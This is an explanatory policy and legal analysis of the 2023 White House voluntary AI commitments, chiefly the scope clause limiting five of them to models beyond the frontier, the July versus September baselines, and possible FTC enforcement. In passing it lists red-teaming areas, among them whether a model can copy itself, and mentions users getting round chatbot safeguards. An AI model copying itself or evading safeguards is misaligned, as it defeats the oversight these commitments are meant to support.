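# The 2023 White House AI commitments and their limit to models more powerful than the existing frontier

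## What the companies promised, and the sentence that limited it

The White House voluntary AI commitments are eight promises about safety, security and public trust that technology companies made to the Biden administration. Seven companies signed on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. Among other things, the companies promised to test new AI models for dangerous abilities, guard those models against theft and tell the public what the tests found.

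A sentence near the top of the document limits any commitment that mentions particular models to models more powerful than the existing frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at a given time. A company can therefore release a weaker model without publishing a safety report and still keep its commitments. The sentence includes neither a date nor a measure of power, so it is difficult to say how weak the model has to be.

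### The announcement and the signatories

Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023 to press them on the safety of their products. The July event took place in the Roosevelt Room of the White House. *Pool Reports of July 21, 2023* (Smith, 2023) lists the companies' representatives as Brad Smith of Microsoft, Kent Walker of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection, Nick Clegg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Adam Selipsky of Amazon Web Services. Biden spoke for about five and a half minutes and left without taking questions. He called the commitments real and concrete, but he also said that managing the risks of AI would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight" (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

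Three days later, analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the seven companies included most of the organisations with the expertise and supercomputers to build systems at the frontier. They called the deal "a meaningful development" for that reason (CNAS, 2023).

On 12 September 2023 the White House announced a second group of signatories, made up of Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Some of these companies train large models, while others mainly sell software, chips or data services. They signed a revised document, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), or September text. Its limiting sentence compares a new model with the signing company's own most advanced model instead of with the industry's best. The White House announced the last signatory, Apple, on 26 July 2024 in *Biden-Harris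 Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

### The eight commitments

The wording that the first seven companies accepted is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which is the July text. Under its headings of safety, security and trust, the companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, using both their own staff and outside experts;
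2. share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from disloyal insiders;
4. encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses, for example by paying bounties;
5. give users a way to tell that audio or images came from an AI system;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and what people should not use them for;
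7. put a priority on research into societal risks such as bias, discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with large social problems such as climate change and cancer.

To red-team a model is to test it by trying to make it do harmful or unintended things. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot for help growing a dangerous pathogen and, if it refuses, rephrase the request twenty different ways to see whether it keeps refusing. Under the July text, the companies must give significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; what happens when a model operates tools or physical systems; whether a model can copy itself; and societal harms such as bias. The companies choose the tests, and the commitment includes no common series of tests or benchmarks, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's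 AI Safeguards* (2023).

The companies also did not say what they would do after a bad test result. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien thought it natural to assume that test results would inform the decision to release a model, but they found no explicit process for this in the commitments. As worded, the first promise would let a company red-team a model, discover something alarming and release the model anyway.

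Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission. Ee and O'Brien mention that senior American officials, among them Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, had warned that China might try to steal leading companies' models. To guard against theft and leaks, the third commitment requires companies to give access to the weights only to staff who need it, run a programme for detecting insider threats and store the weights in a secure environment. The seven companies disagreed about whether a company should publish its weights on purpose, as Meta had done with some of its most advanced models, and Ee and O'Brien count this question among the notable omissions.

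A system card, or model card, is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. The July text uses neither name, only "transparency reports" and "reports", but companies usually publish a system card to meet the sixth commitment. Each report should cover the company's safety evaluations, limitations that affect how people should use the model, the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies may withhold findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. The commitment sets no deadline, and WilmerHale observed that it also doesn't specify how often companies should report or in how much detail. It is therefore hard to call a report a breach on the wording alone if it appears weeks after the model or is only a page and a half long.

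The labelling commitment covers only audio and visual content. Its methods are watermarking, which puts a detectable signal into a file, and provenance data, which records where the file came from. In its fact sheet of 21 July, which the policy archive AGORA reprints as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House described the commitment more broadly, as letting users know when "content is AI generated". Within weeks, Ee and O'Brien noticed this gap, which would leave a campaign of machine-written disinformation in plain text unlabelled. This is one of two places where the White House promised more in the fact sheet, the version most people read, than the companies accepted in the commitments themselves.

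### Voluntary, and meant to be temporary

The commitments do not bind companies as a statute or contract would. On the day of the announcement, O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, reported for the Associated Press that the companies had promised some third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold them to account. James Steyer, head of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, told the agency that history gave little reason to trust technology companies' voluntary pledges. Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, described the same gap as a design flaw, since nobody had created a mechanism to monitor the companies or inform the public about what they did.

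One possible route to enforcement is through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Section 5 of its founding statute lets it act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has treated a company's failure to keep a public promise as one. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that a company could face such a case if it ignored its commitments. The limiting sentence could matter in that case, because a company cannot have deceived anyone by failing to report on a model if it never promised to report on models of that sort. Its lawyers would presumably first ask whether the model was covered.

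The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, and Biden promised both executive action and work on legislation. His executive order on AI followed within months, and a later administration rescinded it. Wang and colleagues point out that the commitments outlasted the order. Whether they still hold in 2026 depends on which newer laws count as covering those issues.

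### The scope clause

The limiting sentence appears directly above the eight commitments in the July text, under the label "Scope". This scope clause begins, "Where commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models". A generative model produces new material, such as text, images, audio, video or computer code, while a model such as a spam filter only sorts or scores existing material. The clause then narrows the group to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

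After those words, the drafters gave bracketed examples of models that a new one would have to exceed: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The list is illustrative, since it follows an "e.g." and the general description in the brackets is "any currently released models". It includes no model from Meta, Microsoft or Inflection, although all three signed the commitments.

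The limit excluded GPT-4 and the other models that people were using in July 2023, including those that had prompted the meetings at the White House. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers told their clients that month that the commitments were forward-looking and applied only to the next generation of generative models. Ee and O'Brien read the clause in the same way but welcomed it. They found the announcement notable for explicitly targeting frontier models, which earlier White House statements on AI had rarely singled out. The two readings are compatible because focusing the commitments on the most capable future systems also exempted all less capable ones.

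Hardly any of this reached the public at the time. Biden said in his speech that the companies had an obligation to make sure their technology was safe before releasing it, and he did not mention a limit. The administration's fact sheet described testing AI systems "before their release" and public reports on the companies' AI systems, but it left out the scope clause, which is the other place where the fact sheet went further than the document. O'Brien and Miller, working from the White House statement, also described safeguards for AI products in general. The full text was public, and OpenAI reprinted it, including the clause, in its own announcement. But a person who followed the news that day would reasonably have concluded that every new model from these companies would come with outside testing and a public report. Some of the later disagreement over whether companies broke their word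 comes from the difference between that impression and the clause.

### How to judge a release

To decide whether a company owed anything under the commitments when it released a certain model, a reader has to settle four matters.

The first is whether the scope clause limits the commitment at all. The clause applies only "where commitments mention particular models", and a promise to support research on privacy, for instance, does not obviously mention any. A commitment that falls outside the clause applies regardless of how powerful the model is.

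If the clause does apply, the threshold depends on what "current" means. It might mean July 2023, when the companies signed, which would fix the threshold at the level of GPT-4. Or it might mean the day the new model is released, in which case the threshold would rise with every advance by any competitor. Under the September text, a company compares a new model only with its own best model.

The model must be "overall more powerful", but the drafters gave no test, score or threshold for deciding this. A model can write better code than its rivals but reason worse about science, or match them on everything at a tenth of the price. Whoever applies the clause has to decide what counts as power and how to combine different measures of it.

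Last, the red-teaming commitment covers only "major public releases of new models within scope", and the reporting commitment covers only "new significant model public releases". An internal tool is not a public release, and an update to an existing model may not count as a new model. Even a model well above the frontier might fall outside both commitments if it is released only to a few selected customers.

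Suppose that in the summer of 2024 one of the seven original signatories launched a chatbot model without publishing a report on it, and that the model beat GPT-4 on most tests but trailed the best rival of the day. The reporting commitment applies only to releases within scope. If the new model is compared with the models of July 2023, it was probably in scope and the company broke its promise. This is uncertain because the model did not beat GPT-4 on every test, and "overall" could be read either way. If it is compared with the best models of summer 2024, it was out of scope and no report was required. If the company had offered the model as an experimental preview to a few thousand testers, it could also argue that no significant public release had yet taken place.

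## Which of the eight commitments the limit covers

The scope clause limits five of the eight commitments: red-teaming, weight security, vulnerability reporting, labelling and public reports. The paragraph on each of these includes the words "in scope" or "within scope". The paragraphs on information sharing, research on societal risks and help with large social problems do not, so those three commitments apply to a company however weak its models are.

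The number of commitments the limit covers depends on wording that is imprecise in several places. Lawyers who summarised the commitments in the summer of 2023 reached different conclusions about what the limit covered, and some left it out.

### The commitments one by one

Each commitment in the White House text has a one-sentence heading and a paragraph of detail. The table gives the words in each paragraph that define its scope, any other condition a model or its output must meet, and the parts of the commitment that apply to every model.

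| Commitment | Words of scope | Other conditions | Parts with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | "new models within scope" | A major public release | Research on red-teaming, on how models reach decisions and on resistance to misuse |
| 2. Information sharing | None | None | All of it |
| 3. Weight security | "models in scope" | The company has not released the weights | None |
| 4. Vulnerability reporting | "systems within scope" | None | Possibly the option of using an existing bug bounty programme |
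| 5. Labelling | "systems within scope" | A publicly available system, launched after the company has its watermarking ready; content that people could mistake for real | Work with industry and standards bodies on a technical framework |
| 6. Public reports | "within scope" | A new and significant public release | None |
| 7. Societal-risk research | None | None | All of it |
| 8. Social problems | None | None | All of it, including support for education and training |

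The limit has its oddest effect on weight security. In July 2023 GPT-4 was the best general-purpose model available, and OpenAI had good reason to protect the model's weights from theft. But the commitment as worded covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier, so it did not cover GPT-4. This probably mattered little in practice, since a company that restricts staff access and watches for disloyal insiders is unlikely to do so for only one model.

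Weight security is also the only one of the five that clearly applies to a model the company doesn't release. A developer that trains a model well above the frontier and keeps it private must still protect the weights, but it need not red-team the model or report on it. Once a company publishes the weights, there is nothing left to protect. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security called the lack of any rule on deliberate release a "gaping hole." He noted that someone posted a version of Meta's Llama 2 language model without the safeguards within a day of its release.

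The vulnerability commitment lets companies either set up bounties, contests or prizes "for systems within scope" or "include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". The second option does not mention scope. It was probably meant to cover the same systems, because otherwise companies would be choosing between a narrow duty and a much wider one for no apparent reason.

The word "systems" also causes difficulty because the scope clause applies to models, while a system is a product built around one or more models, such as a chatbot with a search engine and a filter. The natural reading is that a system is in scope if the model inside it is. However, a company could combine an older model with new tools to make a product that does more than any rival's, and the text offers no way to decide whether that product is in scope.

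Information sharing is the most definite of the three commitments without a limit, because it obliges each company to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing safety standards. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched an industry body for this purpose, the Frontier Model Forum. Ee and O'Brien noted that Amazon, Meta and Inflection were missing from it. The scope clause did not excuse those three companies from establishing or joining a forum of this kind, because this commitment applies however capable their models are.

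The research commitment is looser. Companies "commit generally" to support their safety teams, advance privacy and protect children, among other things. The last commitment uses the word "frontier" only to describe the kind of AI system that companies will help develop for problems such as cancer and climate change. It would be hard to show that any particular release broke either commitment. The drafters applied the limit to the commitments that an outsider could most easily check against a given model, and left it off those where it would have made little difference.

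### "Particular models"

The clause applies "where commitments mention particular models", but none of the eight commitments names a model. The only model names in the document are in the clause's own brackets. Taken literally, the clause would limit nothing and the words "within scope" in five paragraphs would have no meaning, which can't have been the intention.

A more sensible reading is that "particular models" means individual models or releases rather than AI in general. On this reading, the limit covers a promise to publish a report for each new release but not a promise to protect children. This fits the text well, because the word "where" implies that some commitments fall outside the clause, and the drafters repeated the limit in exactly the paragraphs that deal with individual models or products.

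Some lawyers applied the limit to all eight commitments. A legal alert on JD Supra, a site that republishes law firms' notes to clients, described the commitments as applying to generative models above the industry frontier. It left out the opening words about particular models, thereby omitting the distinction between the five commitments and the other three.

The choice between these readings matters mainly for information sharing. Suppose a company discovers that users have found a way round the safeguards on a chatbot far below the frontier. If the limit covers only five commitments, the promise to work toward sharing information about "attempts to circumvent safeguards" applies. If it covers all eight, the company can keep the discovery to itself, even though the same method might work on a rival's best model.

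### Broad headings and narrow paragraphs

None of the eight headings limits which models its commitment covers. The red-teaming heading, for instance, refers to testing "models or systems" without qualification. The public reports heading is just as broad, and the paragraph below it opens with an acknowledgement that users should understand the AI systems "they use or interact with". The next sentence restricts the reports to new, significant releases within scope, which excluded every system the public was using in July 2023.

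The paragraphs refer to "companies making this commitment", which suggests that the heading is the commitment and the paragraph only adds detail. This is a fairly weak argument for holding a company to the broad version, because the scope clause comes before all the headings, and readers of legal documents usually follow a specific statement when it conflicts with a general one. But a person who saw only the headings would have no reason to suspect a limit. *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, listed all eight headings almost word for word and did not mention the clause.

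The red-teaming and reporting commitments also set conditions beyond the clause. A release must be "major" to require red-teaming and "significant" to require a report, and the drafters defined neither word. The red-teaming commitment also requires a new model, while "new" in the reporting commitment could describe the release. On that reading, a company that opened an older private model to the public might have to publish a report but not repeat the red-teaming. The drafters may simply have varied their wording, so this reading is uncertain.

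How many models the words "major" and "significant" exclude depends on what "current" means in the clause. If a model must be more powerful than everything on the market on the day of its release, any model in scope would probably be significant. If it only has to be more powerful than the models of July 2023, many minor releases would eventually be in scope, and companies could use the two words to leave them out.

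The red-teaming commitment also does not explicitly state when the testing must happen. It requires a testing regime "for" major releases and never uses the word "before". The reporting commitment refers to adversarial testing done to judge a model's "fitness for deployment", which implies that companies test before release, but the explicit promise to do so is in the preamble and the public announcement.

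### What the White House told the public

The July text opens with a preamble of about a page, before the scope clause. In it, the White House describes companies' duty to check that a product is safe before the public uses it, which means testing their AI systems, submitting them to outside testers and publishing the results. The preamble does not limit this duty to models above the frontier. However, the duty is not quite a promise, since the list of commitments starts only after the preamble.

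The fact sheet went further and presented the same points as things the companies had agreed to. It also made smaller additions. In AGORA's copy, for example, the companies agree that they should release model weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered", a condition that is not in the commitments.

The White House also described the timing in three different ways. In the preamble, the companies "are making" the commitments immediately, and in the fact sheet they have chosen "to undertake" them immediately. President Biden said in the Roosevelt Room that the companies "will implement" them immediately, according to the White House transcript. A company can't carry out a promise about models it has not built until it builds one, even if it makes the promise today.

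The companies could start immediately on information sharing and research, and they could begin designing a testing regime or tightening security around any models in training. But the promises of testing and reporting applied to none of their products then on the market. Biden nevertheless said that the companies had to test "their systems" and make the results public, and he spoke of labelling AI-generated content in general, not just images and sound.

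### How readers described the limit

Some journalists and analysts mentioned the scope clause, and others didn't. VentureBeat reported on the day of the announcement that the companies had agreed to test AI systems before release, without mentioning that the promise covered only some systems. It quoted Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern business school, who praised the companies for agreeing to thorough testing before they release new models.

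The Associated Press did report the limit, in a version of its story that PBS updated that afternoon. Partway through the story, *Biden announces AI safeguards after meeting with tech leaders*, O'Brien and Miller (2023) wrote that the pledge "mostly only applies" to models more powerful than the current frontier. They explained that available models such as GPT-4 and DALL-E 2 set that level. Their description was more accurate than those of several law firms because "mostly" allowed for the commitments that have no limit.

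Three days later Tim Fist, a technology policy researcher, explained the consequences in his notes for CNAS. He wrote that the commitments would apply only to AI systems more capable than GPT-4. They also seemed to leave out narrow systems, which do one kind of task well but lack GPT-4's breadth. Fist thought governments should regulate narrow systems too, but he considered it nearly impossible to get voluntary promises from everyone who could build one, since far more organisations can do that than can train a frontier model. In his view the limit singled out an important category of systems and kept the number of companies manageable.

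Specialists in AI safety, including Ee and O'Brien, mostly took the clause as a definition of "frontier models". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* described the pledges as covering only forthcoming frontier models "superior to currently available AI systems". Oddly, this definition excludes GPT-4, which most people in the field would have called the leading frontier model of the day, because the clause treats GPT-4 as the frontier that a model has to exceed.

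Law firms' summaries were no more consistent. Davis Wright Tremaine quoted the clause and explained it correctly. WilmerHale summarized all eight commitments and quoted the phrases "models in scope" and "systems within scope", but did not explain what the scope was. For the reporting commitment, it left out the reference to scope and wrote that companies would publish reports on the AI models they release.

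The lawyer Losey (2023) misread the bracketed list of models in *White House Obtains Commitments to Regulation of Generative AI*, writing that the commitments covered "only these models, or models more advanced than these". A new model is covered only if it is more powerful than all the models listed. Losey's reading would put GPT-4 in scope and require OpenAI to guard its weights and pay outsiders to find its weaknesses, neither of which the actual wording requires for GPT-4.

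His mistake is easy to understand, because the sentence is dense and "including" comes just before the list. A reader can take the listed models as examples of "models that are overall more powerful" instead of "any currently released models". That reading cannot be right, because no released model can be more powerful than every released model.

### Whether a broken promise could count as deception

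Under American consumer law, the gap between the message and the text could matter more than it would in a contract dispute. In 2023 several commentators saw Section 5, the FTC's power against deceptive practices, as the most likely way to enforce the commitments. Tech Brew (2023) quoted Bender as saying of the commitments that "there's no teeth here". It reported that Bender and Nonnecke, who also expected little from them, both considered the FTC an effective regulator in the absence of a federal AI law.

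*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, by a lawyer at the firm Kelley Drye, made the fullest case for enforcement. Senior officials of all seven companies had publicly affirmed the commitments at the White House, and some companies had repeated them on their own websites. It makes no difference to the FTC where a company publicly made a promise or whether the promise was voluntary. The commission had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programmes for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. State authorities have almost identical powers under their own laws.

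Woods Rogers' *White House “Voluntary” AI Pledge from Big Tech Signals Business Need* (2023) also says that the FTC could treat a breach as an unfair or deceptive practice, and advises other businesses to take care when writing similar pledges.

Neither firm discussed the scope clause. Kelley Drye's two examples of commitments the FTC could enforce immediately were the promises to test for listed risks and to report publicly on what systems can do. The clause limits both, so on a literal reading the FTC could not have enforced either promise against any model then on the market.

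But the FTC may not judge a company by the text of the commitments alone. As Kelley Drye explained, it considers implied claims as well as express ones and asks what "net impression" a reasonable consumer would take from them. Since neither Biden nor the fact sheet mentioned a limit, a company that released an untested model weaker than GPT-4 might have deceived the public under this test, even if it did everything the text required.

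A company would have two good answers to an FTC claim. First, the broadest statements came from the White House, in the speech and the fact sheet, so the FTC would have to show that the company had adopted them as its own. Second, the company could reply that the limit was never secret. In OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, the limit appears above the list of commitments, so a consumer who read the post would have seen it before any of the promises. A signatory that published only the eight headings, or a general assurance that it tests its AI, would have a weaker defence.

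A deception case would probably start from the broad message, and the clause would count as evidence of what consumers could have understood. It is uncertain how much weight the clause would get. Kelley Drye conceded that most of the FTC's privacy cases end in settlements, so judges have had fewer chances to decide how far fine print protects a company that has made a public pledge.

Kelley Drye's lawyer thought in 2023 that the FTC would probably find ways to enforce the commitments. Since then the commission has become more cautious about at least one use of Section 5 against AI companies. In August 2026 Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the FTC had reopened its case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce customer reviews, and set aside the order against it. The commission concluded that its original complaint did not support a violation of Section 5 and that keeping the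 order would burden AI innovation.

In the Rytr case, the FTC accused the company of giving its users the means to deceive others and of running an unfair service, not of breaking a promise. A company that misdescribes its own safety testing would face a more traditional charge, which the Rytr decision does not rule out. State authorities could also bring such a case under their own consumer laws without waiting for the FTC.

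## More powerful than what: the July and September baselines

The July text sets the baseline at the industry's best released models, and the September text sets it at the signing company's own most advanced model. A company far behind its rivals could therefore greatly improve on its last model and have no obligations for the new one under the July text, but it would have to test the new model and report on it under the September text.

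Both clauses also contain the word "current", which could refer to the day of signing or the day of each release. With two texts, that makes four possible baselines, and the results for the same company can differ with the baseline.

### The two clauses

The White House's September text limits five of the eight commitments to generative models that are more powerful overall than "the current most advanced model produced by the company". The July text used the industry frontier as the baseline and listed examples in brackets. The limit covered five commitments in July too, because the opening words about "particular models" and the references to scope in the individual commitments are the same in both texts.

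The September baseline is usually lower than the July one, though the two are the same for the company with the industry's most powerful released model. A company's best released model can't be more powerful than the industry's best, so any model that exceeds the July baseline is also more powerful than everything its developer has released.

There is one exception, because the July clause refers to models that companies have "released" and the September clause to models that a company has "produced". Suppose a September signatory keeps its strongest model private and releases a slightly weaker one that is still stronger than anything on the market. Read literally, the September clause does not cover the release, because the company has already produced something stronger. The July clause would cover it, because the private model would not count. The drafters may not have intended this difference,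 but a company could rely on it to avoid publishing a report.

The phrase "produced by the company" is also hard to apply to signatories that build few models or none. Wang and colleagues point out that the signatories work in very different parts of the industry, and that tighter security for model weights makes little sense for a company that largely doesn't develop models. If such a company adapts another developer's model for its customers, it is unclear whether it has produced a model. If it later trains its first model, it will have no earlier model to compare it with. A first model should probably always be in scope, but the clause leaves this unclear.

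The July clause also had a separate baseline for image generators, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The September clause has only one baseline model per company, so a company that makes both a chatbot model and an image generator would have to decide whether to compare each new image generator with its previous one or with its best model of any kind.

### What else changed in September

The September document lacks the July preamble, which described companies' duty to make sure products are safe before the public uses them. The White House kept that message in its September fact sheet, which describes testing AI systems "before their release". As in July, the fact sheet mentions no limit on which systems the companies would test.

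In its place, the September text has a longer introduction. It describes the subject as "generative AI (foundation) model technology", where the July text had "AI technology". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many uses. A new sentence recognises that companies have different responsibilities depending on their roles in developing and using AI, and that the way a company ranks and manages risks is "specific to the capabilities of each AI system".

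The qualification about roles suits a group that included a chip maker and a data-labelling business as well as model developers, but the drafters did not specify which responsibilities belong to which role. Nvidia and Scale AI accepted the same eight commitments as Cohere, and each could decide which of them its role excused it from. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments name the companies in each part of the industry and give them separate duties.

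The July text requires companies to give significant attention in red-teaming to all five listed areas of risk, from biological weapons to societal harms, for every major release in scope. Read literally, this would require the developer of an image generator to consider whether the model could copy itself. The September text requires attention to the same five areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

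This removes some pointless testing, but it also lets the company decide what is relevant before it has tested anything. A developer might assume that a model for writing marketing emails has no bearing on weapons. That could be wrong if the model began as a general one trained on a large part of the internet, and the developer would need to test for dangerous knowledge to find out.

The drafters also added a phrase about acting consistently with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations" to the first two commitments. In the red-teaming paragraph, it qualifies a general remark about why testing is important, so it probably has little effect. In the information-sharing paragraph, it limits the information a forum may pass between companies. A supplier with confidential customer contracts could cite the phrase to withhold an account of an attack on its system. The remaining six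 commitments are identical in both texts.

Together, the changes put more releases in scope but reduced what a company has to do for each one. Salesforce, a September signatory, described its work a year after signing in *Tracking Our Progress on the White House Voluntary AI Commitments* (2024). Salesforce reported 19 internal and two external red-teaming exercises, and one result was a 35% reduction in toxic, biased or unsafe outputs from a marketing feature. It went through all eight commitments without using the scope clause to exclude any of its models. For the reporting commitment, it cited model cards for some of its predictive models, which are outside the clause if they only score or forecast without generating anything. Salesforce seems to have treated the commitments as a general programme of responsible AI rather than as duties triggered by particular releases.

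### Fixed or moving

On the fixed reading, "current" means as of the date of signing. For the seven original companies, the baseline is the best model on the market on 21 July 2023. Any later model that beats that baseline is in scope, even if rivals passed it long ago. On the moving reading, "current" means as of the date of each new release, so a company compares its model with the best one available that day.

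Both readings covered the same models in July 2023, so comments from that summer do little to settle which is right. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers come closest to the fixed reading, writing that the limit "means" models more powerful than those already released, including GPT-4 and the others on the list. But they were telling clients what to expect from the next generation of models and did not discuss later ones. Ee and O'Brien took the clause as a definition of frontier models, which fits the moving reading slightly better because the models at the frontier change from year to year. They did not discuss dates either.

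The list of named models, which includes GPT-4 and Claude 2, is the best evidence for reading the baseline as fixed. It covers the frontier in a single month. If the baseline was meant to move, the list would be out of date as soon as somebody released a better model, and the drafters would have had little reason to include it.

The list is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because the bracketed text containing it begins with "e.g." and so gives an example, not a definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's "means" and Ee and O'Brien's "define" both treat the example as a definition. Strictly, being more powerful than every released model is only one way of exceeding the frontier, though the drafters did not describe another.

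The list would also be an odd way to set a threshold. GPT-4 was the strongest general-purpose model at the time, so the drafters could have set a fixed threshold for language models by naming it alone. They instead named language models from four of the signatories, which looks more like a description of the market than a minimum level of capability.

The word "frontier" favours the moving reading, because a technological frontier is the most advanced point anyone has reached, and it moves when someone goes further. "Current" also supports that reading when it appears in a promise about future events. If an athletics federation offers a bonus to any runner who beats the current world record, most people would take that to mean the record on the day of the race.

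The purpose of the commitments partly supports each reading. They were to last until regulations replaced them, which could take years. With a fixed baseline, cheap and modest models would eventually surpass the best models of 2023, so a commitment meant for the most capable systems would apply to most new releases.

If the baseline moves with the frontier, a company that never takes the lead never has to red-team a model, secure its weights or report on it under these commitments. Some of the seven original signatories might have been in that position from the start. The White House is unlikely to have wanted their signatures on five commitments that would never apply to them, although it may have thought any of the seven could take the lead at some point.

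The fixed reading is also easier to follow in practice. A company needs weeks or months to arrange outside testing, so it has to know in advance whether a model is in scope. If the baseline moves, a rival can cancel the obligation by launching a more powerful model the day before the release.

The commitment to protect model weights causes a further problem for the reading in which the baseline moves. It covers models that a company has not released and may never release, so there is no release date on which to compare them with the frontier. If a company repeated the comparison every day, a private model could drop out of scope when a rival launched a better one, and the duty to guard its weights would lapse. It would be more sensible to make the comparison once, when the company finishes training the model, and keep the result, but neither text mentions this.

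The moving reading of the July text seems slightly stronger, because it gives "current" and "frontier" their ordinary meanings and "e.g." marks the listed models as examples. The fixed reading is still a serious alternative. The case for the moving reading is better under the September text, which has no list of models to tie the baseline to 2023. "Most advanced model" would naturally refer to whichever model is the company's best at the time.

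### An example with invented scores

Suppose a single number could measure how powerful a model is. When company A signs the commitments, the industry's best model scores 100 and A's own best scores 70. Soon afterwards, A releases a model that scores 80. Some years later, when the industry's best scores 130 and A's best scores 115, A releases a smaller model that scores 110.

| Text and reading | A's model at 80 | A's model at 110 |
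|---|---|---|
| July text, fixed reading | Out of scope (baseline 100) | In scope (baseline 100) |
| July text, moving reading | Out of scope (baseline 100) | Out of scope (baseline 130) |
| September text, fixed reading | In scope (baseline 70) | In scope (baseline 70) |
| September text, moving reading | In scope (baseline 70) | Out of scope (baseline 115) |

Whether the commitments cover the first model depends only on which text A signed, because the model is 10 points better than anything A had made before but 20 points below the industry's best. Whether they cover the second depends only on the meaning of "current", because that model is more powerful than every model that existed when A signed but weaker than both A's own best and the industry's best on the day of its release.

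Between these two releases, A must also have produced the model that scores 115. If a rival had already reached 130 by then, the July text, on the moving reading, did not cover the 115 model. A would have improved by 45 points since signing, while the industry improved by 30, and the five limited commitments would never have applied to A. A company can stay exempt in this way for years, as long as another company stays ahead. On the fixed reading of the July text, A's exemption ends when it first releases a model above 100.

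If A had signed the September text, the 80 and 115 models would both have been in scope, because each was A's best so far. The moving reading exempts the smaller model that A released after the 115 model. That smaller model scores 30 points higher than the 80 model, which A had to red-team and report on shortly after signing. It could also reach more people than the 115 model if it is cheaper to run.

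The order of release matters too. If A had released the 110 model before the 115 one, both would have improved on its previous best, so the September text would have covered both and A would have produced two reports instead of one. A company could therefore avoid some testing by launching its largest model first, although it may have ordinary commercial reasons for doing so. If it launches both models on the same day, the text does not make clear whether the smaller one should be compared with the company's previous best or with the larger new model.

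The July and September texts have the same effect on a company that leads the industry, as long as it has no stronger private model. Suppose company B made the models that scored 100 and 130, and then releases a cheaper one at 120. Under either text, the cheaper model is in scope on the fixed reading and out of scope on the moving reading. The September change therefore mainly affected companies behind the leader, which probably included all eight new signatories.

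These results depend on the large assumption that one number can measure a model's power. Much of the difficulty with real models comes from that assumption.

### No explanation for the change

There appears to be no public explanation of why the clause changed. When the White House announced the eight new companies, it called their promises a "second round" that built on those of July and did not mention the different wording. It listed twenty governments it had consulted while developing the commitments, but not what any of them had asked for.

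Others described the two rounds as the same. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), a law firm's note published that day, described the new commitments as "mirroring" July's, which is true of the eight headings but not of the scope clause. FedScoop's *Eight more tech companies join White House commitment to manage AI risks* likewise reported that the newcomers had joined the original seven in one set of commitments.

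Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* reports that in July the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, called the subject "a moving target" and expected another round of commitments as the technology changed, but he was speaking generally, not about the baseline. Plushcap's *Cohere joins enterprise focused cohort on White House AI commitments*, a short summary of a Cohere post, describes the guidelines as "updated". If that word came from Cohere, at least one signatory knew it had accepted a revised text, but a third party's summary is thin evidence.

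The most likely reason is that the July clause didn't suit the new group. Salesforce described itself and the other seven as "enterprise" AI companies, meaning they sell mainly to businesses. Few of them were trying to build the most powerful model, so with an industry-wide baseline most would have signed five commitments that might never apply to them. A baseline of their own made those commitments more likely to apply. The new wording on roles, relevant risks and contracts also suits businesses that sell AI tools to other companies. This explanation fits the text, but no official or company appears to have confirmed it.

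There appears to be no public record of any July signatory adopting the September wording. The September announcement lists only the eight new companies as making commitments that day, and the archived White House website holds both documents. OpenAI's reprint of the commitments has the July clause. Wang and colleagues quote both clauses and state that the White House "modified the scope", which could suggest that the new clause replaced the old one for every company. But they cite no agreement by the first seven companies, and changing a voluntary promise would normally require the consent of the company that made it.

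If the July signatories kept their own text, and its baseline moves with the industry frontier, the commitments are oddly stricter for Cohere and IBM than for Meta and Amazon, which have far more money and computing power. Cohere and IBM have to red-team and report on a major new model whenever it improves on their previous best, but Meta and Amazon don't have to until they overtake the whole industry.

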